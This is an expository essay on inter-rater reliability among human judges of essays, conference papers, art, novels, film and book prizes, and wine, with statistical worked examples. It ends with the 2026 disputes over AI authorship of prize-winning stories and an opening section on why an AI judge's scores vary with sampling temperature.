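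When a change should not affect the verdict, the share of reversals sets a minimum on the judge's error rate. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories in both orders and reverses its verdict on 30 of them, and that one story in each pair is better. Each reversed pair contains one wrong verdict, which makes at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, or 15 percent. The judge could be right both times or wrong both times on each of the other 70 pairs, so its error rate could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent. If it had reversed none of its verdicts, its error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

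## How far people agree on essays and research papers

AI judges now mark essays and review conference papers. Researchers measured how well people agree on both tasks long before language models existed, and those results are the standard for any comparison of AI and human judges.

### Essays without a rubric

*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) traces the research back to 1912, when Starch and Elliott sent copies of one English exam paper to 142 English teachers and asked for a mark out of 100. The marks ranged from 50 to 98. Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics, but the marks for a geometry paper varied even more. They suspected that some teachers took off marks for untidiness while others ignored it.

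Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The readers used nine grades and had no common standard, because the researchers wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received seven, eight or nine.

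With 53 readers, though, a few stray grades are enough to spread a paper's grades across the whole scale. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is more informative. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average grade from 53 such readers would have a reliability of about 0.96. That average could rank the papers very dependably, even though two individual readers would often disagree.

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, they found substantial agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought" with different standards. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar pattern among 20 readers of 38 essays, but their three schools were so weak that they could have arisen by chance. In Diederich's 1961 study, readers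 in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. This could mean English teachers are closer to the common standard, or only that their grades contain less noise.

At California State University, White tested whether readers score consistently by slipping two essays into a huge batch and having the same readers mark them again a year later on a six-point scale. Meadows and Billington report that 20 percent of the second scores matched the first, 58 percent were within one point and 83 percent were within two. Two rolls of a die would match 17 percent of the time, be within one point 44 percent of the time and be within two 67 percent of the time. Two essays are a very small sample, and these may have been unusually hard to score, but the result is a reason not to assume that an experienced reader has a settled opinion of an essay.

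### The "definitive" grade

English exam boards handle disagreement by deferring to senior examiners. Before marking begins, the senior examiners choose some pupils' answers and set a "definitive" mark for each. The board then adds these answers to other examiners' on-screen queues, where they typically make up about one in twenty of the answers. The examiners don't know which answers are tests.

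Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, analyzed about 16 million of these checks from the summer 2017 GCSEs and A levels, which pupils in England take at about 16 and 18. They did the analysis for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. They calculated the average and spread of the gaps between examiners' marks and the definitive marks on each question, then combined these figures across each qualification to work out the probability that a candidate would get the grade the definitive marks imply. This probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of getting that grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification.

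These figures depend on the width of the grades as well as the quality of the marking. Suppose examiners' totals for a script follow a bell curve around the definitive total, with a standard deviation of 4 marks. If the script is in the middle of a grade that is 10 marks wide, about 79 percent of examiners would give it that grade. If the grade is only 6 marks wide, 55 percent would. An exam that bunches candidates together will therefore do worse on this measure than one that spreads them out, even if examiners mark both equally carefully.

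*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a commentary from the British think tank HEPI, estimates that only about 20 in every 100 candidates taking A levels in English language, English literature and history get three right grades. "Right" here means matching the definitive grade, which is the grade senior examiners would have given. That grade is a standard for comparison and may not be the correct one. Rhead and colleagues point out that more than one mark may be justified for some answers, although the exam boards' systems record only one. If most examiners settle on a different mark, the definitive mark may itself be the mistake. The 0.52 rate of agreement with the definitive grade therefore shows that nearly half of the grades could have been different if senior examiners had marked everything, not that nearly half were wrong.

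### What raised agreement

Exam boards use a rubric, called a mark scheme, to tell markers what to reward. The most consistent finding about these schemes, according to Ofqual's research review *Standardisation methods, mark schemes*, is that they need to be clear. Meadows and Billington also report re-marking studies by Murphy from the late 1970s. First and second markings of papers in O level English, the predecessor of the GCSE, correlated between 0.75 and 0.93, far above the 0.31 for Diederich's readers. The comparison is loose, because the writers, questions and markers were different too. Murphy's correlations for mathematics papers were between 0.98 and 1.00. Agreement tended to be lowest on exams that relied most on essays and highest on those with tightly structured questions.

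Marks can correlate highly and still give many candidates different grades. In a 1992 study, Taylor had moderators re-mark GCSE coursework folders, and their marks correlated between 0.87 and 0.97 in English and between 0.91 and 0.97 in mathematics. The re-mark would still have changed the grade of about 20 percent of the candidates.

Training examiners has had mixed results. Lunz and O'Neil followed examiners for ten years and found that most kept their personal level of leniency despite retraining before each session. When senior examiners gave feedback to markers of A level English in 2000, most markers became no more accurate, and a few who began very severe or very lenient got worse. Experience may matter more. Myford found that, among judges of school drama performances, novices' severity shifted about four times as much over a month as experts' did.

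Double marking, in which two people mark independently and the board combines their marks, doesn't require the markers to agree. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes how Wiseman, in 1949, had four examiners mark each essay in the 11-plus, a school selection exam, by general impression. Wiseman thought that differences between self-consistent examiners gave a "truer" all-round picture of a child's ability. In a 1964 experiment by Head, four biology teachers marked 290 exam scripts, and their marks correlated 0.64 on average. When Head averaged the teachers' marks in pairs, the correlation between the averages was 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.78 for pairs with no teacher in common, and the correlation was probably higher because many of the pairs shared a teacher.

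Cox objected in 1967 that multiple marking was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time" and did not reflect greater agreement about the essays. Pilliner replied that this would be true only if each examiner marked very consistently but disagreed strongly with the others. If examiners agree fairly well, their combined mark validly expresses their consensus and becomes more reliable as the team grows. This answers only part of the objection, which Ofqual calls "quickly quashed", because examiners who agree may still share a bias, such as a preference for neat handwriting.

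Later studies found smaller benefits from double marking. Black analyzed 512,224 marks from live exams in six subjects and found that double marking improved reliability only slightly. One reason may be that single marks were already more reliable than in earlier studies. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a second marker raises a reliability of 0.31 to 0.47, but raises 0.90 only to 0.95.

The main objection to rubrics is that they increase agreement by narrowing what examiners assess. Meadows and Billington say that a stricter mark scheme often harms validity, because examiners can't give high marks to a good answer that nobody foresaw. Testing a smaller part of the curriculum also makes scores more reliable, but encourages schools to teach only that part. In 1956, Bull had candidates answer 4, 8, 16 or 32 questions in the same total time. Markers agreed more as the number rose to 16, partly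 because shorter questions had to be more specific and so drew more predictable answers. Such questions are less useful to a school that wants to assess extended argument, even though markers agree more on them.

General-impression marking avoids that problem, but it has drawn the complaint that raters read hastily and let first impressions decide, as Gardiner (2004) notes in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*. In a study by Shi that Ofqual describes, examiners who marked by general impression gave similar scores but very different reasons for them, so they disagreed about what makes writing good even where their scores matched.

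Some evidence suggests that mark schemes don't distort the order of candidates much. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* compared ordinary marking of extended answers with two methods in which judges compare whole answers without giving marks. All three produced very similar rank orders. So the narrowing objection is probably strongest where a mark scheme also changes the questions, as in Bull's experiment.

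### Journal reviewers

Reviewers for academic journals agree about as well as Diederich's readers did. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. Larger studies reported lower agreement, possibly because small studies that found low agreement went unpublished. Bornmann and colleagues therefore consider reports of high agreement less credible than reports of low agreement.

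Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the mean of 0.34 were correlations, which Bornmann and colleagues squared to make them comparable with ICCs. But the correlation between two equally reliable reviewers already estimates their reliability, so squaring made those nine values too low and pulled the mean down.

Kappa gives lower values for reviewer agreement than the ICC does, and researchers dispute whether it understates that agreement. Part of the gap comes from turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose two reviewers' scores follow a bell curve and correlate 0.34, and each reviewer recommends the half of the manuscripts they scored higher. They will agree on about 61 percent of the manuscripts, compared with 50 percent by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.22.

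The other complaint is that kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most manuscripts, as with the two editors who each accepted 5 poems in 100. If two reviewers each recommend only a tenth of the manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 85 percent. But Meadows and Billington note that plain percentages look artificially good when most cases fall into one category. Two reviewers who each picked a tenth of the manuscripts at random would still agree on 82 percent of them, nearly all rejections.

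### One conference, two committees

A journal or conference usually bases its decision on several reviews and some discussion, so the decision should be more reliable than one reviewer's opinion. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested this by running its whole review process in duplicate on about a tenth of its submissions.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to each paper and reached its own decision. Authors answered both sets of reviews, and the conference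 accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 percent of the papers, and Lawrence 20 percent. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). This time each duplicated paper had its own pair of committees, which did not know about the experiment. The results covered 882 papers.

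| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if both committees had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 | about 46 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 | about 310 |
| Both reject | 101 | 580 | about 526 |
| All papers | 166 | 882 | 882 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Split decisions, as a share of all acceptances | 49.4% | 50.6% | 77.3% |

In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 percent. Both committees rejected most of the papers, so the disagreements make up a larger share of the acceptances. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. Each disputed paper accounts for one of these, so 203 of the 401 acceptances (50.6 percent) were of papers that the other committee rejected. This means that two committees would have a 23 percent chance of disagreeing about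 a newly submitted paper, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference reran its review.

The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the 23.0 percent disagreement rate was 35 percent lower than expected from random choice, equivalent to a kappa of about 0.35. For 2014, kappa was 0.33. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept between 38 and 64 percent of the accepted papers. But the second experiment, with five times as many papers, had almost the same result and showed no sign that the conference's growth had made its decisions more arbitrary.

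The two 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and their supervisors about the split decisions and got feedback on 99 papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the paper was a borderline case on which there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the respondents stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had missed a serious flaw that the other found, such as an incorrect proof, rather than because their tastes differed. The experiment may also overstate disagreement a little. For 50 papers, the authors replied only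 to the reviewers who had given higher scores, which could have widened the gap between the committees.

Even people who know a paper well can disagree about its quality. In a separate survey from 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed on which paper was better about a third of the time.

François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, proposed a simple model of the 2014 result in which committees reject every paper that fails basic standards, then flip a biased coin for the rest. Using an early figure of 60 percent for the share of acceptances that would change under a second committee, François estimated that 56 percent of submissions met the standards, and suggested that accepting about that many would almost eliminate arbitrariness. Fitted to the 2021 data, the model implies that about 46 percent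 of papers met the standards. It also predicts that if the committees had accepted 34 percent of papers instead of 23, only about 25 percent of acceptances would have changed under a second committee. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 43 percent, using area chairs' records of which rejected papers they would be willing to accept. Reviewers evidently disagree about which papers are adequate as well as about which adequate papers to accept.

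Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After adjusting for how severe each reviewer was, they attributed half of the variation to differences between papers that reviewers agreed about and half to individual reviewers' opinions. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But their estimate of one half describes single reviews, while each committee's average combined at least three. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75. Working backward from 0.55 gives a reliability of only about 0.29 for one review, and the 2021 scores, which correlated at 0.575 before discussion, give about 0.31. Both are close to Bornmann and colleagues' 0.34 for journals. The estimate of 0.50 may be higher because reviewers who discussed a paper moved closer to each other without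 moving closer to the other committee.

### Did the papers with higher scores do better?

By 2021, Cortes and Lawrence could also compare the 2014 scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero given its standard error of 0.05. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

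Acceptance probably brings a paper citations by making it better known, so a correlation across all submissions would partly measure the effect of the committee's own decision. Analyzing accepted and rejected papers separately avoids this, but it creates another problem, because accepted papers mostly have high scores and a correlation shrinks when one of the measures covers a narrow range. Suppose scores and citations correlated 0.30 across all submissions and both followed a bell curve. If the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. So the narrow range probably explains some of the contrast, and the evidence that reviewers can't rank good papers is weaker than it seems from the two correlations.

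Citations are a useful criterion because they come from thousands of researchers who never saw the scores, but they measure influence rather than quality. NeurIPS treated the two as separate in its instructions and told reviewers that a technically strong paper might generate little further work. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations miss a paper's use in industry or public policy. For the rejected papers, citations also aren't fully independent of peer review, since other reviewers decided where many of those papers appeared. Some of the 0.22 correlation could therefore reflect tastes that reviewers at different conferences share. A low correlation with citations shows that the scores forecast influence poorly, which matters less if reviewers were scoring rigor.

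The reviewers also forecast, yes or no, whether each paper would have an impact, and rated their confidence in their own review. Among accepted papers, the forecasts correlated 0.16 with citations and the confidence ratings 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. Confidence predicted citations better than the quality scores did, even though it was less consistent between the two committees, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.55 for quality.

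Cortes and Lawrence also argue that a conference should not pursue consistency for its own sake. If reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected. Of the rejected papers they traced, 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal, and one had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted.

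## How far people agree on novels, poems and art

When two conference reviewers disagree about a paper, at least part of the gap can reasonably be treated as error, because both are trying to apply a common standard. People have no such standard for how much they like a painting, so researchers who study taste ask each person to rate the same works twice, which separates settled preferences from changes of mind.

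### Private and shared taste

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 young women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces on a seven-point scale twice, a week apart. For the paintings, a woman's first and second ratings correlated 0.71 on average, while the ratings of two different women correlated about 0.20. For the faces, the figures were 0.80 and roughly 0.5.

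The women were fairly consistent about the paintings, then, but in different directions. Leder and colleagues measured this with the beholder index, which Hönekopp had introduced in 2006 for judgments of faces. It uses the same parts of a score as generalizability theory. The work's own level represents shared taste, and the judge's particular response to that work represents private taste:

beholder index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

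About half of the women were told to follow their own taste. In their ratings of the paintings, private taste had a variance of 1.342 and shared taste 0.460, which gives an index of 1.342/1.802, or 0.74. For faces, the variances were 0.677 and 1.179, and the index was 0.36. A second version of the index also counts severity as private taste, because a woman who gives every painting a low mark may like paintings less. That version gives 0.79 for paintings and 0.44 for faces. Leder and colleagues summarize the two versions as about 75 percent private taste for abstract art and 40 percent for faces.

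These percentages are shares of stable taste. Of all the variation in the ratings of paintings, private taste made up 46.5 percent and noise 22.6 percent. For a study that reports only correlations, a rough index of private taste is 1 minus the ratio of people's agreement with each other to their agreement with themselves. Here that is 1 − 0.20/0.71, or 0.72.

An inter-rater coefficient treats private taste as error, which is misleading if the aim is to predict enjoyment. If one woman gives a painting a 6 in both weeks and another gives it a 2 in both weeks, predicting a 6 from the first and a 2 from the second would be right for both. By the attenuation formula, a perfectly repeatable judge that reflected only shared taste could correlate at most √0.20, or 0.45, with one woman's ratings. A judge that also reflected her private taste could reach √0.71, or 0.84. That improvement would require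 information about the woman, because the first judge already accounts for everything about the paintings that people agree on.

A stable response isn't necessarily a considered one, though. A woman who marked down every painting that reminded her of her dentist's waiting room would do so in both weeks, and the index would count this as private taste, or as shared taste if all the women had the same prejudice. The 0.71 is also an average, and some people are probably much more consistent than others. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, had people rate their enjoyment moment by moment during short dance and landscape films. Most people's ratings were similar on a second viewing, but how similar they were varied notably from person to person.

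Leder and colleagues asked the other women to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings, so the women were much worse at judging which paintings other people like than which faces. Any judge who tries to set personal taste aside and speak for the public could have the same difficulty.

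The raters were mostly psychology students with little knowledge of art, and few people would have recognized the paintings. Leder and colleagues think famous works might produce more agreement. They also cite earlier findings that people agree more about representational art than about abstract art, so the 75 percent figure may not apply to a novel with characters and a plot.

Hume would have expected people with practice and knowledge to agree more. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough*, tested a version of this idea with 50 art history students and 50 psychology students. The students rated three abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Winter, on 14 scales such as "warm–cold" and "lively–still". They agreed about whether the works were warm, heavy or happy, but not on the other 11 scales, and they agreed especially little on how much they liked the works. The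 art history students knew far more about art, but this made little difference to how much they agreed. Students are not the rare critics Hume had in mind, and Specker and colleagues deliberately chose fairly similar works, which gave the students fewer differences to agree on. But the result suggests that people can disagree about what a painting is like even before they judge how good it is.

### A high alpha from many judges

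In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which treats a poem or a collage as creative to the extent that judges who know the field independently agree that it is. The judges get no training or definition of creativity, and each goes through the works in a different random order. They compare the works with one another rather than with those of great artists. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just reflect neatness.

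Researchers who use the technique commonly report reliabilities between about 0.70 and 0.90. These are usually Cronbach's alphas or similar coefficients, which describe the average of the whole panel. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backward gives the typical correlation between two judges, r, from alpha and the number of judges, k:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

| Alpha for the panel | Two judges' correlation, panel of 5 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 20 |
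|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

An alpha of 0.80 from 20 judges therefore means that any two judges agree less than two journal reviewers do. A more extreme case is Leder and colleagues' ratings of paintings, where alpha was 0.92 although two women's ratings correlated only about 0.20. About 47 women rated the paintings under each set of instructions, and for a panel of that size the formula converts a correlation of 0.20 into an alpha of 0.92. Leder and colleagues warn that alpha can strongly overstate agreement when the panel is large.

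The 0.92 measures how closely the average from another 47 similar women would be likely to match this one. A poet whose work goes to a single editor, or a researcher who compares an AI judge with a single expert, needs a figure for individual raters instead.

The technique also depends on who counts as a suitable judge. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), James Kaufman and colleagues had 10 experts and 106 nonexperts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The nonexperts agreed poorly with one another, and their ratings didn't match the experts'. If creativity is whatever suitable judges agree on, the ratings can't show which panel was right. A researcher has to choose judges on other grounds, as Hume did when he listed the qualities of a true critic, and so does anyone who replaces the experts with AI.

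### Novels without their covers

Readers usually know a novel's author and genre before they start reading. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) tested how much readers can tell from the prose. They gave 48 Dutch readers a 250-word fragment from each of eight novels, with the titles and authors removed and the main characters' names cut to initials. They asked the readers to rate how literary each fragment was on a scale from 1 to 7, without defining "literary".

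The researchers compared the results with a survey of about 14,000 readers, who had rated whole novels from memory after seeing only the author and title. Four of the eight novels had scored between 5.5 and 7 in the survey, and the other four between 3.5 and 5. In the blind test, fragments from the first four averaged 4.75 and fragments from the others averaged 4.25. The most and least literary novels were the same in the survey and the blind test, but the two rankings of all eight correlated at only about 0.45. Two thrillers rose to third and fourth place in the blind test, ahead of two novels that the survey had ranked among the most literary.

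The thrillers' label may have lowered their ratings, since some readers in the survey explained a low rating with comments such as "It's a suspense novel". But readers who finished a whole thriller may also have had good reason to rate it lower than a fragment. A fragment has style but almost no plot, and one reviewer had called the plot of one of these thrillers predictable. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen compare rating a fragment to judging a wine by a single drop. Separating the effect of reputation would take an experiment in which only some readers of the same text see the author's name.

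The ratings also varied a great deal between readers. The averages and spreads imply an ICC of about 0.18 for a single reader, counting differences in severity as error, and a reliability of about 0.91 for the average of all 48 readers. The 0.18 is probably too low for novels in general, because van Cranenburgh and Koolen left out books that nearly everyone considers unliterary. Each reader rated each fragment only once, so we can't separate private taste from noise.

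Readers' explanations suggest that they disagreed partly because of taste. Most of them associated elaborate language with literature, and they often noticed the same phrases. But when a character in one novel compared herself to Pac-Man, one reader cited the phrase as a reason for a 6, finding the writing surprising, and another cited it as a reason for a 1, calling the writing a hodgepodge. Several readers marked down another fragment because it mentioned soccer.

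The survey ratings may contain prejudices, and a model can learn them. A statistical model from 2017 explained 61 percent of the variation in the ratings from the text alone, and its predictions for most of the eight novels were closer to the survey than the blind readers' ratings were. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen caution that such models may be detecting a book's genre or the author's gender. Survey readers rated literary novels by women half a point lower on average than those by men, so a model that recognized women's writing and rated it lower would match the survey more closely.

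### Film juries and book juries

Prizes provide decades of expert verdicts, although most juries announce only a winner and perhaps a shortlist. Dean Simonton reported in 2004 that seven film juries, including those for the Oscars, the Golden Globes and the BAFTAs, agreed quite well. Over 28 years of awards, alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 across ten categories.

In *By Unanimous Decision*, Dekker and Popik reanalyzed the same awards and found that much of this agreement was about films that no jury had picked in the category being measured. For best picture, Simonton's data contained 310 films that had won or been nominated for that award and 822 that had succeeded only in other categories. Every jury gave those 822 films a zero for best picture, which alpha counts as agreement. When Dekker and Popik kept only the films with a win or nomination in each category, alpha fell from 0.76 to 0.60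 for best picture, from 0.78 to 0.52 for best director, and from 0.59 to 0.03 for musical score.

They proposed a measure, β, that ignores the losers. If juries can honor at most p different films, actually honor a, and would honor m if they agreed completely, then β = (p − a)/(p − m). It is 0 if every award goes to a different film and 1 if agreement is complete. The seven juries gave roughly 224 best-picture awards, since the Golden Globes have two a year, and these went to 124 films. If the juries had agreed completely, about 32 films would have won, so β is 100/192, or 0.52. The average β across categories was 0.51. Every jury gave at least 20 percent of its awards to films that no other jury honored, and the BAFTAs gave 45 percent.

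It's hard to say whether 0.51 is high or low. Two juries choosing at random from the hundreds of films released in a year would rarely pick the same one, so the juries clearly have something in common. But Dekker and Popik point out that juries may be influenced by earlier awards in the same season, or may try to differ from them. New York's film critics started their awards partly as a counterweight to the Oscars. Such a jury might pass over the film it thinks best if that film has already won elsewhere, so its choice wouldn't be based purely on quality.

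Book juries agree much less. *What Do Book Awards Signal* (Dekker and de Jong, 2017) compared prizes in the United States, France, and the Netherlands and Flanders, and found almost no overlap between the books that different juries honored. An earlier thesis, *Book awards as indicators of literary quality* (de Jong, 2015), reached a similar conclusion about three American and three Dutch-language prizes, including the Pulitzer and the National Book Award.

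The jurors might still agree about most novels, because prize data record only the very top of each jury's ranking, where disagreement tends to be greatest. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 likewise agreed much more on papers' scores than on which papers were the best. De Jong also found some outside support for the juries' choices. Consumers rated the honored books above books in general, though they didn't buy them in great numbers, and a comparison with later anthologies showed moderate agreement between experts over time. The three-country study found evidence of a consensus across juries, readers, sales and lasting recognition only in the United States.

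Juries that choose different books can still share a bias. *The rule of tome* (2024) examined every novel shortlisted for the Booker, the Pulitzer or the National Book Award between 1963 and 2021. Longer novels were significantly more likely to win. The result held after adjusting for the author's gender and readers' ratings on Goodreads, whether length was measured in total pages or relative to the rest of the shortlist.

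The paper's suggested explanations include that long novels resemble the classics, that judges take length as a sign of effort, and that judges have to justify their decisions. It treats the pattern as a reason to doubt that awards indicate merit, but length may be relevant to a novel's merit. The adjustment for Goodreads ratings accounts for how much readers enjoyed the books, but not for how ambitious the books are. All three prizes favor longer novels, and comparing their lists of winners would not have revealed this.

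### The same wine three times

Each film or book jury decides only once, so its record can't show whether it would decide the same way again. Wine competitions allow a direct test, because a judge can taste from the same bottle several times without knowing it. Robert Hodgson did this at the California State Fair by hiding three samples of one wine among the others a panel tasted (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008).

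In Hodgson's study of wine judges, only about 10 percent of the judges scored three samples from the same bottle within the range of a single medal. About another 10 percent sometimes gave one sample a bronze and another a gold. Differences in taste between people can't explain this gap, because the same judge gave both scores to the same wine. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen cite the study as evidence that wine experts perform at chance level. That claim is too strong, because Hodgson found that in about half of the panels, the awards depended only on the wine.

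The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels provides a similar test for music because it draws lots to decide when each finalist plays. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order and timing of the pianists' performances helped predict their final ranking, and that those who played first tended to rank lower. The draw is unrelated to how well anyone plays, so the jury must have misjudged some of the pianists, though the pattern doesn't show which ones.

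Ginsburgh and van Ours also used the draw to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of talent. They found that a higher rank led to more success later, even when the pianist owed it to a lucky draw. A jury can therefore help create the reputation that later seems to confirm its judgment. Lagios and Méon (2024) found that winning the Goncourt, France's main literary prize, increases a novel's sales and its number of Amazon reviews, but also makes those reviews more likely to be negative. This may be because the prize attracts readers whose taste the book doesn't suit. Since an award can affect both sales and reader reviews, neither is a reliable way to judge the jury's decision afterwards.

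Book juries, unlike wine judges, usually know whose work they are judging. Radboud University's *Author background influences literary debut prizes* describes research by Anne Oerlemans, who obtained the unedited minutes of a Dutch jury for first novels. The jurors took authors with another career less seriously. When they thought such an author's book too weak for the shortlist, they mentioned the author's job or background more often than they did for full-time writers. The minutes can't show whether the job changed the verdict or the jurors brought it up afterward to explain the verdict.

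*De winnaar is een boek dat qua vorm, inhoud en denkkracht* (2023), a study of Dutch literary prizes, also concludes that juries cite qualities of the book, but that their perception of quality depends largely on circumstances such as the publisher, the author's demographic background and earlier awards. The publisher and earlier awards could themselves reflect quality, since a good writer is likely to attract a good publisher and win other prizes, but this reasoning doesn't apply to demographic background.

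### What a prize certifies

Two disputes in 2026 raised the question of what a jury vouches for when it gives a story a prize. In May, readers alleged online that AI had written one of the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reports that the AI detector Pangram classified that story and two others as at least partly AI-generated. Kejera objects that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write nonstandard English. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, the literary magazine Granta, which published the winners, asked Anthropic's Claude about the story and got the reply that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The story's author denied the allegation.

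The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped documents and concluded that the winners had not used AI. It then named the disputed story the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to a report on the website Repeating Islands. Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in the fall. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had attributed almost all of the winning story to AI, which the author denied (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The prize said in a statement on its *Press* page that an independent forensic investigator had analyzed the metadata of four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of work, and that the review found no evidence of generative AI. The author kept the award. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary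 award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has led people to ask whether the accusations reflect bias.

These reviews dealt with authorship, which has a ground truth. Drafts and timestamps are evidence of who wrote a story, but not of whether it was better than the other entries. Book juries rarely honor the same titles, so a different panel would quite likely have picked another winner from the 7,806 entries, whether or not AI was involved.

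Critics of the Commonwealth winner made this second complaint too. The novelist Marlon James told people to forget about AI for a moment and look at one of the story's similes. Global Voices also quotes Lina Abushouk's argument that what counts as "authentic" postcolonial prose has become so formulaic that a language model can reproduce it convincingly. If so, juries may be rewarding the formula, which would be a problem even if the winners wrote every word themselves. Louise Doughty, who chaired the jury, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving. Finding out whether AI wrote it would not settle the disagreement about its quality.

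Whether authorship should affect the verdict depends on what the prize is for. A jury judging only the words on the page has no reason to change its mind on discovering that a machine wrote them, but the discovery matters a great deal if the prize honors a writer's achievement or a truthful account of experience. The Global Voices article argues that a good story would be less good if AI had written it, because it would lack the authenticity of human experience. The Caine Prize seems to want to vouch for both the writing and its origin. From 2027 it will require declarations about AI use for every submission and from every shortlisted writer, and will give judges guidance on raising concerns.

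Judges may not be able to tell from reading a story whether a human or an AI wrote it. *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) describes a 2024 story competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that allowed students to use AI if they documented it. Park and two other literary scholars judged 41 stories without seeing the documentation. Humans alone wrote sixteen, AI alone wrote four, and the rest were collaborations. All four AI stories scored in the middle range. A student wrote the winning story with Claude 3 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

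A student wrote one of the stories without AI, over 15 to 30 hours, but before opening the files, all three judges felt certain that it relied heavily on AI.

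## What happens when an AI judges the same work again

Hodgson had to hide identical samples among other wines to test whether wine judges repeat their verdicts. Researchers don't need to hide repeats from an AI judge, because it normally starts each request with no memory of the last one. They can have it mark the same essay a hundred times for less than a dollar.

### Where the variation comes from

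A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting changes the probabilities before the pick. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token.

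Suppose an AI judge has read a story and has a 60 percent chance of giving it a 7, a 30 percent chance of a 6 and a 10 percent chance of an 8.

| Temperature | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 | Chance that three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 49% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

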